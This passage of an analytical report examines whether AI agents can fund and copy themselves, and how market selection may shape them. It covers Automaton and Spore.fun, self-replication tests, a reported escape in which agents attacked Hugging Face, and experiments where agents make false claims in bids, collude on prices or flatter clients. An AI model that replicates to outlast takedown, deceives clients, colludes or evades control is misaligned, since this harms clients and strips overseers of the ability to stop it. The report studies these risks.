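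At level 4, an agent monitors its profits, failures and bans, proposes a change to itself, tests it, and undoes it if results get worse. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent's high-level goal, such as steady revenue, stays as the developer set it. That assumption is doubtful for an agent that edits itself for months, given the experiments on drift.

Real systems need not reach these levels in order. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code but has no income, and a program can copy itself without earning anything.

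The case for feasibility is that each component already exists. Wallets let software hold money, some suppliers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency, and agents can write and deploy code. This doesn't show that the components would work together for months without help. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that early mistakes build up over long jobs and that updates can break things that used to work, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow trade, or only some of the time. That makes a self-funding agent easier to imagine, but an agent with a single trade would struggle to pay for itself if that trade stopped being profitable.

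### Income and running costs

An agent funds itself, on this account, when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are for running the model (inference), outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

Suppose that running the model costs $1 an hour, or $168 a week, and that the agent earns $200 a week. That leaves $32 for everything else. A server at $5 a day would cost $35 a week, so the agent would lose $3 a week before paying for any tools or mistakes.

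Both figures come from Qu and colleagues' examples, but they describe different systems, so they aren't evidence that a single agent has run at that cost and earned that income. The company MiniMax reported the hourly cost for its M2.5 model under certain configurations. The income figure comes from a LinkedIn post reporting that an agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts.

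An agent can also meet the condition on average and still run out of money. Suppose its costs are $190 a week and it earns $400 every second week, for an average profit of $10 a week. If it starts with $100 and earns nothing in the first week, its money is gone before the first payment arrives.

An agent that runs out of money may not be permanently lost. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) point out that an agent on a blockchain merely freezes when its wallet is empty. Anyone could revive it years later by adding money, as long as the blockchain is still running. An agent on an ordinary rented server is less durable because the host may delete its files when payments stop.

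### New copies and shutdowns

An agent at level 3 survives as a lineage, so losing one copy matters less. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence is that new working copies start faster than people shut old ones down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Suppose each agent starts 0.3 copies a day on average and has a shutdown rate of 0.2 a day. The lineage then grows at a rate of 0.1 a day and doubles in about seven days. If the shutdown rate rises to 0.35 a day, the lineage halves about every two weeks.

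A small lineage can die out by chance even when the condition holds. If the rates are constant and agents start copies and shut down independently, a lineage that begins with one agent dies out with probability λ_takedown / λ_spawn. With a takedown rate of 0.2 and a spawn rate of 0.3, that probability is two in three. If the lineage begins with ten agents, it is less than 2 per cent. But shutdowns often aren't independent. If all the copies rent the same company's model, for example, the company could close all their accounts at once.

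This condition is linked to the previous one because copies cost money. Suppose the agent that earns $200 a week has total running costs of $180 and gives each new copy a week's costs to start with. It needs nine weeks to save for one copy, or about 0.016 copies a day. To start 0.3 copies a day, it would have to earn about $560 a week. An agent that barely funds itself can therefore copy itself only very slowly, unless someone else pays or it steals computing power.

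*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) tests this kind of growth in a simulation of self-copying servers that share files for payment. In one run of 510 simulated days, the researchers set the servers' income above anything they could realistically earn from file sharing. They suspended the income when the population reached 60 and restored it when the population fell below 40. There were 268 births and 190 deaths, and after the initial growth the population stayed between about 40 and 80. The copying mechanism worked and the supply of money controlled the population, but the run can't show whether such servers could earn the money themselves.

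Copies also need a way to share money. Qu and colleagues describe three: separate wallets, one wallet shared with the developer, and separate wallets from which each copy pays the developer part of its surplus. They expect the two that benefit developers to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer could also stop the copies by taking the money out.

### Automaton

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen drew wide attention with an open-source agent that he described as the first AI to earn its own existence. The project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes how it works. When someone first runs the software, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, obtains access to computing services and starts following a prompt from its creator. Its balance then determines how it operates:

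- With enough money, it uses a leading model and has all its functions.
- When money is low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks.
- When money is nearly gone, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of revenue.
- At zero, it stops.

An automaton can edit its source code, install tools and rewrite a file that describes its identity while it is running. The software logs each change, limits how often changes happen and protects a file of core rules from editing. A successful automaton can create a child by renting another server, putting money in the child's wallet and writing its first prompt. The child inherits the core rules. The highest-ranked rule forbids harming people, even if obeying it means the agent runs out of money.

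This is the developer's description of what the software can do. The evidence that any automaton has supported itself is much weaker. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter, quotes the launch page's statement that the first automaton was already "earning". In an interview two days after the launch, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were running, that they used up server credits within minutes each time he added $1,000, and that he had maxed out his credit cards to keep up.

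So Wen was supplying much of the money. The software also includes a command that lets an agent's creator add funds. Wen was vague about which strategies made a profit, saying that successful traders don't reveal their methods. That may be true, but without those details nobody else can check whether the agents earned anything.

The copies were also less independent than the design suggests. Automatons ran on Conway Cloud, whose servers Wen bought, so one person could probably have switched off an agent and all its copies together. Automaton has features from levels 3 and 4, but there is no public evidence that it reached level 2.

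Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the project increased the distance between AI systems and human feedback. In a post that ForkLog quotes, he argued that the result is currently "slop" rather than solutions to people's problems. If he is right, the project also has a commercial weakness, because few people will pay for such output.

Six months after the launch, the Portuguese technology site Pplware still carried an article, *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, that described the design and repeated the promise of self-funding but gave no earnings. Without an automaton's accounts, it's impossible to tell whether the experiment succeeded or Wen stopped paying.

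### Spore.fun

The evidence is better for Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a decentralised computing service, launched in December 2024. Its agents run in trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. Each agent issues a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on attention, promotes it on the social network X, and pays for its computing with the money it raises.

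An agent can reproduce once its coin is valued at $500,000. Its offspring inherit its settings with some random changes. If the coin doesn't reach that value in time, for instance within 14 days, the agent deletes itself. Accounts of the details differ. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) reports that a successful agent has two offspring, coin holders vote on their characteristics, and a deleted agent's money returns to its parent. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the leftover money goes to a common treasury.

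The valuation is the coin's current price multiplied by the number of coins that will ever exist. An agent whose coin has a valuation of $500,000 may have far less than that to spend, because selling many coins at once would push the price down.

Hu and Rong followed the agents for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, examined blockchain records and interviewed two of the developers. The developers also shared data with them, so the study isn't fully independent, but anyone can look up coin launches on the blockchain. The agents posted, issued coins and reproduced as designed. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. On 18 May 2025, only the original was still active. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

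People had to intervene to keep the lineage going. Traders and bots known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new agents and bought up each new coin as soon as it appeared, leaving little for anyone else. Hu and Rong report that snipers wiped out a whole generation. The developers changed the launch procedure, then changed it again when ordinary buyers complained about the new version. Because the developers made these adaptations, the lineage falls well short of level 4.

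The agents also depended on organisations that could stop them. Sealed processors protected the keys to their wallets, but the developers had a kill switch, and X could suspend accounts or restrict automated posting. Because the agents earned their income by attracting attention, they couldn't keep running for long without a platform.

The copies, Adam and Eve, started with identical settings, but within about two weeks Adam had rejected a proposal to let people contribute to the design of the agents' children, while Eve had welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and to chance in the language model's output. This is only an anecdote about one pair of agents, but it suggests that checking one copy may not tell an owner much about another.

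The money came from people who bought coins, presumably hoping to sell them for more. Some made large gains, and others probably lost money. An earlier agent, Terminal of Truths, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In the summer of 2026, an agent emailed the philosopher Toby Ord to ask for help paying for its continued existence, according to Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails*. Gifts and speculation can pay for servers just as wages can, but they depend heavily on novelty, so later agents that ask for money will probably raise less than the first did.

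It isn't clear whether the original Spore.fun agent is still running. Writing in 2026, Hu and Fangting describe the project in the present tense, but they rely on the earlier case study and give no newer count.

### What agents can earn

Agents already make many payments, most of them small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 386,665 registered agent identities on 26 blockchains. On one of those blockchains, it counts 11.64 million payments in 30 days through x402, a standard for machine payments. A registered identity may not belong to a working agent, and a payment doesn't show that the seller made a profit. There were also many sellers relative to buyers, so a new agent may struggle to find customers.

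Much of the trading attributed to AI agents isn't autonomous, although trading looks like an easier way for software to make money. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveys more than 1,900 AI-themed cryptocurrency projects and examines ten investment agents closely. Most agents didn't execute trades by themselves. Developers said the vast majority of agents on platforms with more than 17,000 launches were only basic connections to other services. Public blockchain data can't reliably show whether a person approved a trade, so profits in a wallet with an agent's name on it are weak evidence that the agent earned them.

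The best evidence about paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the results. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. When the test was introduced in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects to an acceptable standard (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*).

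The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 could complete 16.1 per cent of the freelance jobs it was assessed on, compared with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Evaluators could assess only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Its score would still be 14.6 per cent if it had failed all the remaining projects.

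If an agent attempts $200 jobs and is paid only for the 16.1 per cent it completes successfully, it earns about $32 per attempt on average, so it makes a profit only if an attempt costs less than that. This rough estimate is generous because it assumes that the agent wins every job it bids for. The index also leaves out projects that require dealing directly with clients, so it doesn't test whether an agent can find work, clarify a vague request or settle a dispute. But a real agent could choose the jobs it does best. The freelancing agent's small programming jobs, for example, are probably easier for it than architecture.

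To choose well, an agent has to know when its work is good enough. In the index, AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as human evaluators did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model remained flawed. An agent that relied on a similar judge to check its work would send clients a lot of bad work and might not understand why they stopped hiring it.

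Newer models do better on some office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 per cent against a marking scheme. This score doesn't show how much the models could earn, because a client may pay nothing for a job that is only two thirds right.

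An agent that runs a business has to handle pricing, marketing and bookkeeping as well as the work it sells. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small office shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and gave discounts. Anthropic later reported better results with newer models and better tools, though people still did the physical work.

Hobbyists' reports are mostly discouraging too. *Inside an AI-agent economy*, by Void Stitch, describes five agents that made 85 purchases from one another over 37,727 cycles but brought in no money from outside. *day 58 the gap* reports that agents had spent 58 days building products without finding one that worked. One of their tools had many users but no revenue. In *I deployed an AI agent to chase a $5,000 bounty*, an agent entered 22 competitions in 17 hours, used 194 of its 200 credits and made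 nothing. These anecdotes are unchecked, and owners of profitable agents have good reason to keep quiet, but the reports are still a useful counterweight to the claims on launch pages.

Some agent may well be covering its costs already, especially if its computing is cheap and it does a narrow kind of work. The public evidence is too limited to say how many such agents exist or how long they last.

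### Tests of self-copying

Spore.fun's agents reproduced through software that people had built for the purpose. Evaluations of self-replication test whether a model can do the necessary work itself. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two models with freely available weights had produced separate running copies of themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the component skills separately. Given ten tries at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups when the tasks were in their hardest versions. The institute concluded that models at the time weren't a credible threat, because they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

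Both studies predate the models of 2026 by more than a year, so they can't show the limits of current agents. Fudan's higher figures don't mean that its models were more dangerous, because making one copy in a prepared setting is a much smaller task than keeping successive generations of copies running.

Outside a test, nobody prepares the setting for an agent, so it has to find a host that will accept it, pass or avoid identity checks, and keep paying. Hosts can notice unusual activity and close the agent's accounts, and each closure adds to λ_takedown. A test that ends when the first copy starts can't measure that rate. Tests can also underestimate agents, since an agent outside a test might get help from a person or have weeks to keep trying.

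The freelancing agent could easily copy its scaffold, a modest set of files that a second server could run within minutes. But it rents its model, so the copy would depend on the same kind of supplier as the original, and a supplier that recognised the pattern could cut off both. An agent with its own copy of a model's weights wouldn't need a model supplier, but each copy of the agent would need hardware powerful enough to run the model, so it would have to earn more.

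## What market competition selects for

If unprofitable agents shut down and owners copy the profitable ones, the mix of agents in a market changes, even if no agent is trying to survive. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of selection could shape AI as it shapes wild animals, and most of their arguments are theoretical. A few recent experiments have tested the narrower question of how competition affects agents' accuracy, honesty and prices.

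### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Agents in a market could meet all of them:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another. Two freelancing agents that rent the same model can have different prompts, tools and memories, and their edits to themselves add to the differences.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents. A copied scaffold is identical to the original unless someone or something changes it.
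- Unequal survival: some variants leave more copies than others because of traits that they pass on. An agent that can't pay for its server stops running, while the owner of a profitable one may start five more.

Selection requires that differences in survival result from inherited traits. While Sigil Wen kept paying for his automatons' computing, their survival probably depended more on his money than on their code, so selection had little effect. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a test for regulators that adds the practical requirement that the AI have access to the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

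Agents also inherit more than animals do. A full copy of an agent starts with every note and tool that the original acquired, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength their parent built through work.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study mathematically how much difference this makes. In each generation of their model, a lineage faces one of two situations, and only the members that chose the right action reproduce. Let p be the probability of the first situation, f the fraction of members that choose the action suited to it, and m the number of offspring that each successful member leaves. The lineage's average growth rate is

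p log(mf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − f))

and it is highest when f equals p. Suppose that only web jobs pay in 80 per cent of months, only data jobs pay in the rest, and a copy that picks the wrong kind goes bankrupt. A lineage that puts every copy on web work does best in most months, but it dies out the first time data jobs pay. Putting 80 per cent of copies on web work gives the fastest long-run growth. Compared with a lineage that splits its copies evenly, this one would typically be about seven times as large after ten months. Selection favours whatever makes a lineage grow, which may differ from what gives a single copy the best chance of a profit.

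Lo and Zhao then compare three ways for a population to adapt. In Darwinian evolution, each member keeps the behaviour it inherited, so the population changes only as better-adapted members multiply. This is slow when the best behaviour starts out rare. If one agent in a thousand has a variant that doubles relative to the rest each generation, the variant needs about ten generations to reach half the population. In Lamarckian evolution, members also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. Lo and Zhao prove that if learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution slowest. Self-modifying agents in a market could therefore adapt much faster than they would through selection alone.

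### The argument that selection will make AI dangerous

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to AI in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that companies and armed forces will develop many AI systems, copy the successful ones and drop the others, which is enough for selection to begin. Competition will also push these organisations to hand over more decisions to AI, because those that hold back will fall behind. Hendrycks argued that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever its motives. A system that deceives its overseers or gains influence is more likely to last because it is harder to replace. If such systems became more capable than people, people could lose control of their future.

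The claim that selection produces selfish agents needs more defence than any other step in the argument. Selection favours whatever traits lead to more copies, so if people copy only helpful systems, it will favour helpfulness.

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a related argument about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines the term as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment without anyone directing it. An example is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed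 for memory and processing time. Simulations like this have produced parasites and arms races that nobody designed.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that evolvable AI could be dangerous long before it matches human intelligence, just as viruses are dangerous without being intelligent. They also doubt that breeding AI as farmers breed animals would be safe. Farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which have little effect on how easy the animals are to control, but people select AI for cognitive ability, which may have a large effect. Even if a developer favours docile systems, a social platform may favour engaging ones and a criminal may favour ones that can break into computers. Attempts to remove harmful systems could make the problem worse, because the survivors would be those best at evading removal, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

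### Whether today's AI is domesticated

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in their 2025 paper *The Selfish Machine*. They agree that superintelligent AI could gravely endanger human societies if it went "feral", meaning it competed and reproduced without human supervision. But they describe present AI as domesticated, because people choose which systems to keep and mostly want them obedient and helpful.

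In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry uses the same distinction against the PNAS paper. That paper had presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but people chose the coding benchmarks that determined which of the machine's agents had offspring. Boudry accepts that many people now modify and copy AI systems. He compares them to the thousands of breeders who produced the various dog breeds, and argues that their varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will become selfish. He also points out that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

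The chess example gives limited reassurance about agents, since a chess program has no money to spend and no servers to rent. The comparison with dog breeders is better, but it shows only that a market with many human selectors needn't produce an AI that seeks power. The market may still not produce honest or careful agents, and Boudry himself notes that tobacco companies have designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible.

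Boudry published a short version of his objection in PNAS, and the original authors answered it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make these points:

- Breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.
- Deception could give AI systems leverage over people, and they could use this to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation.
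- Models have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in one test they broke into other computers to do so. The authors say that this didn't result from evolution, but that it makes an ecosystem possible.
- When the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators shouldn't wait for certainty.

In *What Does AI Want?*, a further response, Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, citing people who died from air pollution because their countries rejected nuclear power. He adds that dog breeders also knew nothing of genetics and judged animals by what they could observe. He doesn't think present models deceive in the biological sense, because that requires the deceiver to gain something that affects its survival or reproduction, and a deployed language model gains no such thing from misleading a user.

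That may be true of a chatbot, but it needn't be true of a self-funding lineage of agents. If an agent's misleading bids win jobs, and the income pays for copies that inherit its bidding instructions, then deception directly increases the number of copies. This would be real deception by Boudry's definition, even if the agent had no conscious intention to deceive. He would presumably call such a lineage feral, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore agree on much of what to prevent and disagree mainly about how close the danger is.

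### Where deployed agents fit

Spore.fun is a useful test of the distinction because its developers wrote the rule for reproduction, as breeders would, but traders' behaviour determined which agents met it. The case study covers only 14 agents, too few to tell whether any inherited trait spread because it helped agents survive.

The freelancing agent would also fall between the two scenarios if its owner ran 20 versions and each month replaced the least profitable with altered copies of the most profitable. The owner controls copying, as a breeder does, but if the owner judges the agents only by profit, clients determine which traits survive, and nobody may have decided that the agents should be honest. The terms "breeder" and "ecosystem" each combine two separate matters, who controls copying and what determines which agents are copied. The danger of agents that nobody can stop depends mainly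 on who controls copying. Honesty or quality could gradually decline even while every agent remains under its owner's control, because that decline depends on what gets an agent copied.

Some readers answered Boudry by citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That was a serious loss of control, but an escape leads to evolution only if the agents leave modified copies of themselves that survive at different rates.

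### A simulated market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which no one judged the agents' traits. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent received the same calculation, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submitted an answer.

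Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One of two rules also applied. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit per token they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent took its place. To make the new agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation".

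The agents had no information about which market they were in or whether they could go bankrupt. They got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rules either, so neither it nor the agents could plan around them.

Rewriting could change the agents even without selection, for instance if Claude tended to make prompts longer. The researchers therefore ran a neutral version with no money, in which two random agents left each round and altered copies of random agents replaced them. They ran each version ten times. These are the averages for the first and last rounds:

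| Version | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

At first, the average agent lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market, where it answered 37 per cent of questions correctly, and about 209 in the token market. At those rates, both would go bankrupt in their fifth round. To break even in the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time. In the token market, it had to write no more than 100 tokens, however bad its answers were.

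Selection may not explain all of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the accuracy market, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs. The neutral rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that random rewriting may have favoured careful prompts. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral runs, although token use wasn't. The fall in accuracy in the token market is more striking because accuracy rose in the neutral runs.

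Selection in the token market was also severe. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In the accuracy market, surviving prompts told the agent to work step by step and check its calculations.

### Correlated traits

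Accuracy fell in the token market even though the market put no price on it. This happened because language models often do long calculations by writing out the steps, so prompts that forbid the steps save tokens but cause mistakes. Biologists call two traits correlated if they tend to vary together, so that selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was similar in each version of the experiment.

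A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, gives the size of the effect when copying is exact:

change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative reproductive success

Suppose two agents write long answers and are right 90 per cent of the time, while two others write short answers and are right 10 per cent of the time. If one of the long-answer agents goes bankrupt and a copy of a short-answer agent replaces it, average accuracy falls from 50 to 30 per cent. The market selected only for brevity, but accuracy and reproductive success have a covariance of −0.2, which equals the 20-point fall.

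The result depends on what the agents could do. Pilgrim and colleagues gave them no calculator, and with one they might have produced answers that were both short and correct. An owner who noticed the link between short answers and wrong ones could therefore break it by supplying a better tool, but links that nobody has noticed are harder to break.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some settings after a pilot. The agents didn't trade or negotiate. Few real clients would keep paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, though clients who can't check an answer might pay for longer than they should. Still, the experiment shows that competition can remove a useful trait without any agent seeking an advantage.

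### Agents that learned from losing bids

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could respond deliberately to competition. It used 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's work. Each bidder had a private profile with its true costs and abilities, but the client knew only what the bidders claimed. In one scenario, the client wanted an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charged $3,500 but needed 21 days, and the other needed 10 days but charged $6,500, so neither could truthfully promise what the client wanted.

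After a five-round session, an agent received the result and feedback, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. Each run included only one such update. GPT-4o acted as both the client, which chose a winner, and the auditor, which checked each bidder's claims against the bidder's private profile and counted the false ones.

These are the results when the instructions allowed the bidders to misrepresent themselves:

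| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% | 70% → 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 24% | 92% → 94% | 66% → 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% → 30% | 94% → 96% | 64% → 70% |
| GPT-5 | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% | 78% → 86% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 42% | 90% → 90% | 50% → 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% → 46% | 94% → 98% | 72% → 82% |

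Deception was already common before the agents adapted. Even when the instructions didn't mention deception, the models made false claims in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. The update can't have introduced deception, though it may have made it more frequent or more effective.

The increase in win rates is hard to interpret. The "before" figures are the same as those from an earlier test in which each bidder made a single proposal. In that test, Qwen won 12 per cent of the time as the first bidder and 2 per cent as the second, so most contests apparently had no winner, although the client's instructions required one. In the researchers' multi-turn tests, the two bidders' win rates always total 100 per cent. If the contests after the update also always had a winner, two equally good bidders would each win half of them, and Qwen's 56 per cent could reflect little or no improvement. Ying and colleagues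 don't explain the discrepancy.

The measures of deception have a similar problem. If a bidder speaks only once, the share of sessions and the share of turns containing a false claim should be equal, but Qwen's "before" figures are 94 and 70 per cent.

Using GPT-4o as both client and auditor is less of a concern because the researchers compared its judgments with those of two human experts in 50 sessions. The experts agreed with its choice of winner 96 per cent of the time and mostly agreed about which turns were deceptive. But they chose winners from the same transcripts, so their agreement on winners shows only that GPT-4o was about as easy to persuade as they were. Unlike the experts, a real client would also find out on day 15 that the shop wasn't finished.

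A smaller test with ten scenarios and three models tried to steer the update towards honesty or deception. Gemini won every contest after honesty guidance, while Kimi won 90 per cent after deception guidance. The test can't show how well honest bidders would have done, because Gemini and Kimi still made false claims after honesty guidance. The auditor found more than five per session for each, compared with fewer than four after unguided updates. The claims appeared in fewer turns, so the agents apparently made more of them in each. The bidders also still had permission to misrepresent themselves, which conflicted with the honesty guidance.

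Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term from biology for a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't outperform. Testing that claim would require a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest ones, and many rounds in which success affected how common each type became. The experiment had none of these. It gives good evidence that the models will make false claims to win a contract when nobody can check them, but weak evidence that one round of self-modification makes such claims advantageous.

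### Training for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for similar effects in models' weights. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write product descriptions, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities and chose between two versions of each text. The simpler method trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought.

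The abstract pairs some gains in popularity with increases in harmful content that were measured with a different model or training method. The figures below all come from text feedback. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its original version, so 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Texts with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
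| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases. The largest increase was for Qwen on social media, where the rate nearly tripled, but most of the others were less than two percentage points. Success and false claims did not always rise together. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold almost nothing extra, while Llama became more popular on social media with less disinformation.

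Like the simulated audience, real people preferred the trained model's texts. When El and Zou showed them pairs of product descriptions by Llama, they chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. Audiences evidently liked something about the new texts, but the experiment doesn't show that the false claims caused the preference.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

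Competition can also fail if sellers learn not to compete. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level by responding to each other's prices, without communicating directly. Economists measure this against two benchmarks. At Nash equilibrium prices, neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. Monopoly prices are those that a single owner of both products would choose to maximise total profit.

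*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) simulated markets with two sellers. Each seller, an AI agent, knew its own costs and sales but saw only its rival's price. After the agents traded in several markets, another model read all the records and rewrote the strategic advice that both sellers received. Tian told this model not to pass on secrets or specific prices in the advice.

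The sellers charged more than the competitive price before they had any advice. Three rounds of rewriting the advice made their prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to its monopoly level, but total profit didn't change significantly. The sellers mainly got better at sharing the gains. For example, they learned to keep a stable difference between their prices and avoid charging exactly the same price. The advice also worked in markets Tian hadn't used to develop it.

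One model wrote the advice for both sellers after seeing both sets of private records, so the experiment doesn't show that agents rewriting their own prompts separately would find the same strategies. In an open economy, though, many agents may rent the same model or copy the same popular template, and competitors could then receive the same advice without anyone planning it.

### When competition rewards honesty

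Whether an honest agent can survive depends partly on what its clients can check. George Akerlof showed why in his 1970 analysis of used cars. Suppose that half of freelance agents are careful and spend $15 on a repair worth $20, while the rest spend $3 on one worth $4. A client who can't tell them apart will pay at most $12, the average value. The careful agents lose money at that price and leave. Clients then expect bad repairs and pay no more than $4, even though good repairs would have been worth more than they cost.

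The accuracy market avoided this because it detected and fined every mistake. Real clients have to pay for computing and can't check everything. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that charged for tokens and also fined mistakes, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Take a careful agent that uses 443 tokens and is right 94 per cent of the time, and a hasty one that uses 160 and is right 10 per cent of the time. If the client checks a share d of the answers and fines each mistake it finds 500 units, their average costs per answer are:

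careful agent: 443 + 30d
hasty agent: 160 + 450d

The careful agent is cheaper to run only if the client checks more than about 67 per cent of answers. With a fine of 2,000 units, checking about 17 per cent would be enough. A larger fine can therefore make up for fewer checks, provided the client can collect it. A fine or a bad review does little to deter an agent that can abandon its wallet and return under a new name.

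Competition between AI laboratories may already reward some kinds of safety. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to develop better tools for alignment, or making AI behave as people intend. Customers may avoid a model that embarrasses them, and a laboratory can retrain a model that performs badly in safety tests. This supports Boudry's view of domestication for models that a laboratory controls, but it offers less assurance once thousands of owners adjust their agents' scaffolds for profit.

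An agent can also learn from the wrong signal, even when the resulting behavior would eventually fail in the market. Lo and Zhao show that if an agent judges its variants by an incorrect target, it converges on that target faster when it generates more of them. Selection on real outcomes can later correct the population, but perhaps slowly. For example, if the freelancing agent aims for five-star ratings, it may learn to flatter clients long before they notice that its code breaks. Selection also favors only what helps a population grow, so it won't correct the flattery if flattering agents keep earning more.

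Better checking by clients doesn't solve every problem. Buyers in Tian's markets could see every price and still paid too much. Someone who buys social media posts may profit from false ones that harm their readers.

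## Why human review can fall behind

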